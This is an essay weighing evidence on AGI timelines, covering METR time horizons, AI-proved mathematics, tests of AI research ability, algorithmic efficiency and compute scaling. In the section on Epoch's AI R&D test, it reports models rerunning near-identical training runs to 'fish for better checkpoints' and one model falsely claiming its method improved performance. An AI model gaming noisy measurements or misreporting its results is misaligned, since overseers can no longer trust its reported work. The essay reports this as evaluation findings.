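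OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes the curve's slope, b, about 0.8. The same curve gives it about a one in four chance of finishing an eight-hour task. Its 99% horizon would have been roughly half a minute, but METR does not publish that figure because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would make the result unreliable.

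A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks several times faster. The people METR timed had never seen the projects before, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

### A working week, give or take

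*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's paper, gives a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Over that period, the horizon doubled about every seven months. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

METR's newest results appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish now doubles every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* had calculated the same rate from METR's January figures and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once trial-and-error training took up a large share of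 spending on computation. The November figures show no sign of a slowdown yet.

These values are very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate its limit. In a post quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, David Rein of METR insisted that warnings about measurement noise were meant literally. METR warned in May that its tasks then could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November update added longer ones.

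Timing people on long tasks is expensive. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set had measured human times, and the rest were estimated. Small choices in the analysis also affect results more as models come to complete most of the tasks in a set. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less.

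The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in human completion times. METR ignores failed human attempts when it averages these times, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were consistently too long or too short by about as much as one person differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that applies equally to all tasks shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

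ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with task length. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take, and the true doubling time would differ from its estimate.

### From hours to a date

To turn the trend into a timeline, a forecaster has to decide how long a task AGI must be able to complete. One view is that a month of work, or 167 hours, is enough, because most office projects take a month or less and a manager can divide up longer ones. Another is that AGI must be able to pursue a goal for ten years, or about 20,000 hours, as the founder of a company does.

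Suppose the 50% horizon was 40 hours in November 2026. The number of doublings still needed is:

doublings = log₂(hours required ÷ 40)

The length of tasks AI can finish would have to double about 2.1 times to reach a month of work and about 9 times to reach ten years. The table gives the resulting dates for the recent doubling time and the older one.

| Task AGI must complete | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
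|---|---|---|
| One month of work | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| Ten years of work | mid-2029 | early 2032 |

The dates are almost five years apart, even though every forecaster in the table accepts METR's measurements and expects exponential growth. Errors in the measured horizon matter much less. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter, every date would be only four to eight months later. Requiring 80% success would add another 9 to 17 months, if the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons still holds.

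All four dates are before 2033, so choosing the longer task and the slower doubling time isn't enough to justify a median of 2040. Someone with that median has to doubt that the trend will continue or that it measures the right thing.

Others think the length of tasks AI can finish will start doubling faster. Doing a month of work instead of an hour takes planning and the ability to recover from mistakes, but a worker who can manage a month may need few extra skills to manage a year. People can also keep a project going for years, so an AI that matched people at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon. A purely exponential trend would never reach that point, because the horizon would still be finite at every date.

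If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together would take 36 months (3.6 ÷ 0.1), and the horizon would become infinite by November 2029. It would pass ten years of work in about September 2028, about ten months earlier than under steady growth.

In March 2025, METR fitted several curves to the growth in task length and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. It has not fitted an S-shaped curve, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. The data therefore can't rule out a later plateau. The doubling time has since fallen from seven months to 3.6, which could be the start of faster-than-exponential growth or a single shift from one exponential to a faster one. Forecasters would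 need several more years of data to tell which, and by then the fastest forecasts would have come true or failed.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and software can check whether an agent has succeeded. METR acknowledges that most jobs are not like this. In its first study, AI agents did worse on the messier tasks, and in a later one their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the length of tasks AI can finish differs greatly between them.

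In the discussion of *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR researcher added that most tasks that take people more than 16 hours are not self-contained, because they involve colleagues, past decisions and changing goals. Self-contained tasks that take a month may therefore be a poor sample of month-long work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap with data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks from inside the companies. He used the same models' scores on Epoch's index to estimate what METR's 80% horizon would be for them, and his estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. His central estimates for the internal horizons are only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would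 predict.

Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If more than one in five of the tasks employees give AI are impossible or lack essential information, no system can reach 80% success at any task length, however capable it is. Employees may also hand over harder work as AI improves, which would hide some of its progress. The gap is probably real, since METR's own studies also suggest one, but the figure of 33 may be too high.

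A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. At the recent rate of growth, AI would close it in about 18 months, which would move the mid-2029 date in the table to early 2031. But Naam thinks progress on messy tasks is slower too. If the length of messy tasks AI can finish starts 33 times shorter and doubles only once a year, it will reach ten years of work in late 2040. A timeline therefore depends more on how fast AI improves at messy work than on how badly it does at it today, and nobody has measured that rate of improvement for long enough to extrapolate it.

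METR has started to test models on work that software can't mark. For its November update, it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which its staff then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People with long timelines can cite these results. But METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it had rated models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This is progress, although METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

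### Whether the right update is zero

Some critics think METR's graph should not affect anyone's timeline. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, argues in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the method has too many compounding errors. When a reader asked how far the graph should move people's views, he answered that "the proper update is zero". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also called it misguided to predict future AI from the graph.

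METR accepts many of the individual criticisms. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support, but still believes the core results. The errors found so far are far too small to have created the trend. The horizon has grown from two seconds to about 40 hours, a factor of 72,000, while the largest error in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis was a factor of 2.3. Another benchmark, WeirdML, gives horizons almost four times as long as METR's but a similar doubling time of about five months.

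Witkin's complaint about unrealistic tasks is harder to answer. A forecaster should leave her estimate unchanged only if the horizon were equally likely to grow this fast whether AGI is near or far. That could be true if success at clean tasks were unrelated to the other abilities AGI requires, but it seems more likely that the two are loosely connected. If she gives this much growth a 60% chance if AGI will arrive by 2030 and a 40% chance if it will arrive after 2040, she should move from even odds to 60% for the earlier date.

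A forecaster who gives the chart zero weight can test that view by imagining that the horizon had stayed at two hours since 2025. If the chart is worthless as evidence, the lack of progress should not have lengthened her timeline either, but probably few sceptics would have ignored it.

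## Solved mathematical problems and failures at open-ended work

The gap between AI's performance on well-defined tasks and on open-ended work is widest in research. In 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, yet it failed at research projects that professionals finish in a few months. People cite the proofs as evidence for short AGI timelines and the failures as evidence for long ones.

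### What AI proved in 2026

Patel recalls that language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2024 they could barely solve any high-school competition problems, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they began to solve open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though at first perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried to solve.

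Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* describes more important results that soon followed. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI published ten proofs in mathematics and computer science. By the autumn its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Patel says this took 88 hours. In November the Riemann hypothesis was proved using AI. It is an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

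These results weaken one argument for long timelines. About two years earlier, Patel had asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models trained on so much text never connected ideas from different fields to discover something new. Some people took this as a sign that the models lacked an essential part of intelligence. AI has since produced hundreds of important results in mathematics, many by making such connections.

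However, the proofs are weaker evidence that AGI is near than they would have seemed in advance. A forecaster in 2023 might reasonably have assumed that an AI able to solve a Millennium Prize problem could also do most office jobs. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that GPT-6 can solve such problems and still can't be his video editor. He thinks AI remains worse than people at almost everything. This is the "missing update" again. AI is improving faster than the forecaster expected, but solving such problems takes less general ability than she had assumed.

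### What Ord thinks is missing

Ord considers proof one of several layers of mathematics. Eminent mathematicians once spent roughly half their working lives on numerical calculation, which computers took over completely in the 20th century. Over the last 40 years, software has taken over much of the work of rearranging formulas. Computers are now taking over proof as well, but Ord places it below asking the right questions and opening new fields.

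He argues that a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still need to know which statements to try. The statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page outnumber the particles in the observable universe, so a machine that tried them in order would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Mathematicians somehow find the interesting questions while considering only a tiny fraction of the dull ones.

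Ord also tries to measure how much of the work goes into posing the question. If a conjecture takes 300 bits to write down, whoever poses it has supplied 299 of them, and whoever settles it supplies the last. But bits measure length, and a short answer can be very hard to find, as with the Riemann hypothesis, whose last bit took 167 years.

His examples of new fields are more persuasive. The basic ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry needed no advanced mathematics, and someone could have explained them to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand. Yet people took another two thousand years to think of them. If AGI depends on a conceptual step like that, faster proofs and larger computers might not bring it closer.

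Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI can ask good questions, because no good test of the ability exists. For the same reason, companies have little data to train it with. They have mostly given AI problems that people had already stated, so we would have seen few great questions from AI by now whether or not it could ask them. The lack of such questions is therefore weak evidence for a long timeline. Ord's essay dates from August, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, but both results were answers to old questions, so they don't affect his point.

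He accepts that AI may learn to do this deeper work, perhaps very quickly.

### Patel's reversal

Patel agrees with Ord about what AI has not done, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem *without* the ability to ask powerful questions, suggesting that this ability matters less than people thought. Both claims can be true, because Ord is describing how much of mathematics remains for people to do, while Patel is describing how much AI can achieve before it learns to do the rest. The claims support different timelines only if we also assume something about whether AI needs the missing ability to reach AGI.

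Patel thinks it doesn't, because AI can get there by automating AI research. He argues that proving a long list of conjectures has limited value in mathematics, where the aim is to understand concepts better. AI companies, by contrast, want any method that makes training more efficient or models smarter, and they don't much care whether anyone understands why it works. Persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas could therefore take AI further in AI research than in mathematics.

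His main example is the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design behind today's language models. Researchers had already found that attention, its central mechanism, helped networks carry information across long sequences. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier from the ideas available then.

This argument changed Patel's timeline. He had argued for a year and a half that AI's poor ability to learn on the job would hold it back, and he still thinks that ability is poor. But he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Once it does, he expects a single year to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and AI would then learn as flexibly as people.

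### Whether anyone can check AI research

A computer can often check whether a proof is valid. Cindy Wu objected to Patel on X that AI research is different because someone first has to define what counts as improvement. She thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't game.

Patel answered that good measures already exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He also argued that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images.

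This is a reasonable answer for the training methods that companies use now, because they train models to predict text and also measure success that way. It is less convincing for abilities such as managing a hospital, which nobody can measure both quickly and reliably. Lambert (2026) makes a related distinction in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, which would make experiments much easier and good ideas scarcer relative to good execution, but he doesn't expect this to produce models of a dramatically different kind.

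Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well AI judges ideas. They asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research, then checked whether models preferred the same ones. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Random guessing would score 50%, and with only 92 pairs of proposals, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ten percentage points.

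The researchers agreed with each other on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, until Baig and colleagues had them discuss their differences and kept only the confident answers. If experts can barely agree on which proposal is better, an AI company can't easily train a model to pick the better one. But these were proposals for safety research, much of which has no agreed measure of success. A proposal to make training cheaper is easier to judge, because a company can try it.

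Conceptual advances may be the hardest to check. When Patel interviewed Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, they discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough.

### Paid projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

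The best agent therefore still fails at nearly six projects in ten. But its odds of success have grown from about 1:39 to about 7:10, doubling roughly every two and a half months, which is close to the rate on FrontierMath. If that pace continued, the success rate would pass 90% in about September 2027. This extrapolation is fragile because it uses only two results, and a large part of the rise came from a single model.

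Freelance projects are messier than benchmark problems, but the client has already decided what she wants. Salaried workers have to decide more of that themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards they apply to people. The best two models scored 65% on average. In a smaller trial in February, AI had failed every task that one Epoch researcher gave it, and he had expected that to change by the end of the decade.

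Partial credit can hide an important failure, because one serious error may make a report useless. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI also tested whether AI could make a discovery in AI research from beginning to end (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. The models had to invent a method for improving a language model after its main training. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

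On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, though the model claimed that it had.

Two newer models failed to match the paper's results even though they had probably seen it during training, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

The models' behavior complicates Patel's comparison with mathematics. When they made little progress, both repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look good. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Repeating a noisy measurement enough times will eventually produce a high result, whereas resubmitting a proof can't make a false theorem true. Companies can guard against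 this with fresh tests and more careful statistics, but checking an AI's experiments still takes more work than checking its proofs.

The test is limited evidence for long timelines. It used one invention, which Epoch chose because it had worked. Most new ideas in machine learning fail, and we don't know how many human researchers would have matched this invention with the same time and computing power. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

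### Answering a research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when data have changed. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and further money for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the agent's work as if reviewing for a leading conference.

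One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of the money they had for running costs.

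The agents also had AI reviewers, which identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to start again. This suggests that AI is better at recognising bad research than at doing good research. If so, companies could use AI reviewers to train better AI researchers. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewers saw only bad papers. They might have rejected good ones too.

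Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the work. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model probably didn't cause them.

Twelve collaborators predicted the results in advance. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%, so the rejections should not have changed their views much. The engineering was more surprising, since nine of the eleven who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

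### When AI beats the experts

AI does much better when the aim of research is to improve a number. Kirgis and colleagues list several tests in which agents beat human experts at such tasks, such as making a small language model train faster. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure the judgment involved. They set eight AI research tasks and recruited 24 experts, at least two per task. The person or model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip.

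The main measure is how much computing a model needs to match the best expert's result. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

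The same experiments also support a slower forecast. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores and ignored the computing used, they found that scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. At these rates, AI would become 16 times as efficient at reaching an expert's result in a year, but its final scores would less than double because it is improving only slowly at surpassing that result.

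Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how it could affect timelines. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The probability that better research judgment alone would set off a runaway feedback loop rose from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this substitution naive, because it assumes that the trend continues and that their tasks resemble research at the leading companies.

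Ord and Patel disagree about the second assumption. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and results that software can score. They define research taste to include choosing the problem, but their test leaves that out. Opus 5.5's success therefore doesn't contradict the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found. It suggests that AI can be an excellent experimenter once someone has decided what to improve.

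How much this matters depends on how much of AI research is open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know what share of progress at the leading companies comes from open-ended research rather than from improving results on well-defined measures. If nearly all of it comes from improving those results, their two rejected papers are almost irrelevant to Patel's forecast. Epoch AI has begun to study the question by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating how far AI automates each, but a list of tasks can't show which ones would delay the rest.

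### The size of the gap and the speed of closing

People who think AI lacks a distinct ability, such as knowing when to abandon an approach, will focus on how far it falls short today. On that view, AI may keep improving at defined tasks without ever becoming able to do original research. Those who think the same general improvement drives progress in every skill will focus on how fast the scores are rising, since a system that goes from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year may not need long to close the remaining gap.

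Nobody has measured how fast the gap is closing in the most open-ended research. The Remote Labor Index and TasteVal show trends, but both give the AI a defined job. The study by Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch's test of invention have each produced one set of results so far. Anyone who says that the gap in original research is closing fast, or that it isn't closing, is extrapolating from other kinds of work.

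Both tests can be repeated, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers and stronger models. Suppose they try a dozen papers at the end of 2027. A forecaster might give a 70% chance that the original authors would accept at least half of the AI's papers if AGI will arrive by 2030, and a 25% chance if it will arrive after 2040. If she initially considers the two periods equally likely, she should raise her probability for the earlier one to 74% if the AI succeeds and lower it to 29% if it fails.

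The view that AI lacks a distinct ability would be hard to defend if AI posed a question that mathematicians then built a field around, or if it regularly invented training methods as good as the best human ones. Patel's view can be tested sooner, by the end of 2028. If AI still can't match the best AI researchers by then, despite several more years of mathematical results, then progress in mathematics was a poor guide to progress in AI research.

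Other impressive results would do little to settle when AGI will arrive. On Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil said that by next year he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median estimate for full automation is still 2040. If both advances happen in 2027, they will look like dramatic evidence for short timelines, but he will have no reason to change his forecast because he already expected them.

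## Efficiency gains and the growth of spending

AI companies get more out of each unit of computation every year, and they buy far more computation. People with short timelines cite both trends as reasons to expect AGI soon. People with long timelines reply that most of the efficiency gains go to things AI can already do, and that companies can't keep multiplying budgets of tens of billions of dollars.

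### What "efficiency" measures

Forecasters use the word for at least three quantities:

- the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability
- the price of using a model of fixed ability
- the best ability that a fixed budget can buy

The price of using a model and the cost of training one can change separately. For example, a company can lower the price of using an old model by accepting a smaller profit, which doesn't make training cheaper.

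Cotra based her low estimate of algorithmic progress on the classic study of training efficiency, published in 2020 by Hernandez and Brown. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, they trained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a leading system of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) instead used a statistical analysis of hundreds of past language models to estimate how much of the improvement bigger training runs could not explain. By this measure, the computation needed for a given result fell almost threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The method attributes everything left over to algorithms, including errors. Parker Whitfill, now at METR, has argued that correcting for one bias might reduce the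 22,000-fold total by about a factor of ten. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists later estimates that cover every stage of building a model and range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year.

The best-known figure for the falling price of using AI comes from Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. Across the benchmarks, the price of a given score fell about 13-fold a year.

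Other price measures fall much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how the posted price per token changed for models of equal capability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) has a similar index that gives more weight to heavily used models.

| What the measure follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given score (Roodman and Bye) | 92% (13-fold) |
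| Price per token at equal capability, weighted by use (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | 71% (3.4-fold) |
| Posted price per token at equal capability (Zhu) | 40% (1.7-fold) |
| Posted prices of models already on sale (Zhu) | 7% |

These figures are compatible. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price, so the last row misses nearly all the improvement. Roodman and Bye track the best value available, while Zhu tracks the market as a whole. Roodman and Bye also measure the cost of answering a question, and a newer model may need fewer tokens to answer it.

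Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen at all. But his task data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch's data, so they can't be used to test Epoch's figure. A reader of Roodman and Bye pointed out that AI companies lose money, so some of the fall in price may be a subsidy from investors.

The most important measure for AGI is how capable a system a fixed budget can buy, because nobody can yet buy AGI at any price. It is also the hardest measure to find figures for, because published trends usually track the best model at the time, and the budgets for those models have grown enormously.

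### Slow on old tasks, fast on new ones

Estimates of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on whether the task is easy or hard. On an old task, researchers have already found most of the savings, and some kinds of saving are limited. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that code already using a chip at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast.

There is much more to save on a new task. The first system to reach a given level is often wasteful because its designers cared more about reaching it than about cost, and its owner can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

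So the fastest rates hold only briefly for each ability. A forecaster who applied the 75-fold rate to AGI for several years would be mistaken, even if every new benchmark continued to show that rate.

Some algorithms also save more computation in large training runs than in small ones. AlexNet's 2012 result takes little computation to match, so a study that uses it as the target will miss most of the benefit of such algorithms.

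### What cheaper AI implies about AGI

People with short timelines argue that better algorithms will make AGI possible on existing chips. Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times more effective compute than today's chips can supply in one training run. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they will close that gap in a little over six years without new data centers. At tenfold a year, they will close it in three years. One estimate of the rate for small training runs is 1.5-fold a year, at which closing the gap would take 17 years.

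The main objection is that efficiency studies measure how little computation AI needs to repeat something it has already done. Repeating a result is easier than achieving it first, because a company can train a small model on a large one's answers and knows in advance that the goal is achievable. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the computation needed to match a known ability may fall 60-fold a year, though a participant in the discussion thought this was too high. Few people, if any, believe the frontier advances that fast on a fixed amount of computation.

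Copying probably explains part of the fall in prices, along with better chips and stronger competition. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper by Hans Gundlach, estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Gundlach and his co-authors then looked only at open models, where competition should keep profits low, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. But developers of open models can copy too, so even this figure may overstate progress toward abilities that no AI has yet.

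Prices matter more directly when a definition of AGI includes a cost limit, such as the expert panel's limit of five times the cost of human labour. If the first AI with the required abilities cost 500 times as much as a person, its price would have to fall 100-fold to meet that limit. That would take less than two years at Epoch's rate but nine years at Zhu's. A forecaster whose definition ignores cost should hardly change her date because of falling prices alone.

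### Gains that depend on more computation

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues posed a more serious challenge to the short-timelines argument in late 2025. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy.

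Most of the components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to the transformer, gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced. Testing the components together showed only a 7.9-fold improvement, because their gains overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for less than a 100-fold gain in small training runs, even with generous allowances for inventions they could not test.

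They found much of the rest by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gave the following gains:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and training data
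- 2.6-fold from everything else they included

Together, these changes increased efficiency about 3,360-fold. The first two account for 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, and both increase efficiency more in larger training runs. Much of the apparently steady progress may therefore have come from one or two inventions whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips, rather than from a series of new ones.

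The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline it is measured against. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same efficient design. Their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year simply because they get bigger, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so there is no progress relative to that baseline.

This matters for the biological anchors, which assume the algorithms of 2020. The transformer was already three years old by then, so its advantage over LSTMs should not count as progress toward the anchors. Together, the other changes on the list improved efficiency less than tenfold by 2023, whereas threefold progress each year from 2020 would have improved it 27-fold. Better training data could make up the difference. Gundlach and colleagues left it out of the total but thought it might improve efficiency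 up to threefold. They also did not cover reasoning models or anything else invented after 2023.

Their largest transformer had about 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated the results to runs of more than 10²² FLOP, so small errors in the trend for LSTMs could change the total considerably. Ho and colleagues had looked for scale-dependent progress in the historical record and judged it negligible. Still, an experiment that varies one thing at a time is better evidence than a statistical fit to old models, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it conclusive that past progress favoured large runs.

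They offer two explanations with very different consequences for AGI. In the first, large runs are necessary to benefit from better algorithms. Their extreme example is:

ability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. If T stops growing, better algorithms help only until A equals T, and ability then stays at T². On this view, a shortage of chips would eventually stop progress even if researchers kept improving the algorithms.

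The second explanation is that researchers developed algorithms for large training runs because they expected those runs to happen. If companies couldn't get more chips, researchers would look for ways to make better use of the ones they had, as many academics already do. Cunningham and colleagues mention that algorithmic progress made it possible to match GPT-2's accuracy in predicting text with 700 times less training time in 2026 than in 2019, an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. That suggests people can greatly reduce the training time needed to reach a fixed and fairly modest target when they work on it. But researchers may have discovered some of those methods while building much larger models.

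Finding algorithmic improvements seems to need computation. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most computation to find and test. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

This dispute matters mainly to forecasters who expect growth in computation to slow before AGI arrives. If computation keeps growing, the gains will come under either explanation.

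### Logarithmic returns to scale

AI improves with scale in a way that both sides find congenial. Over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in training computation has raised scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index by roughly the same number of points. Mathematicians call this a logarithmic relationship. Using the slope that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch's data:

points gained = 6.5 × ln(growth in effective compute)

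A tenfold increase adds about 15 points, which is close to the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Without better chips or algorithms, a company that spent $1 billion on a training run would have to spend $10 billion to gain 15 points, $100 billion to gain 30 and $1 trillion to gain 45.

People with long timelines see this as a clear case of diminishing returns, since each step takes ten times as much computation as the one before. People with short timelines point out that progress on the index has still been steady, because computation has grown exponentially and there is no sign of a level beyond which more of it stops helping.

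Whether returns are diminishing also depends on how one measures ability. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. METR measures the length of tasks AI can finish, which has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, about as fast as effective compute. Returns therefore look diminishing on Epoch's index but roughly proportional on METR's measure.

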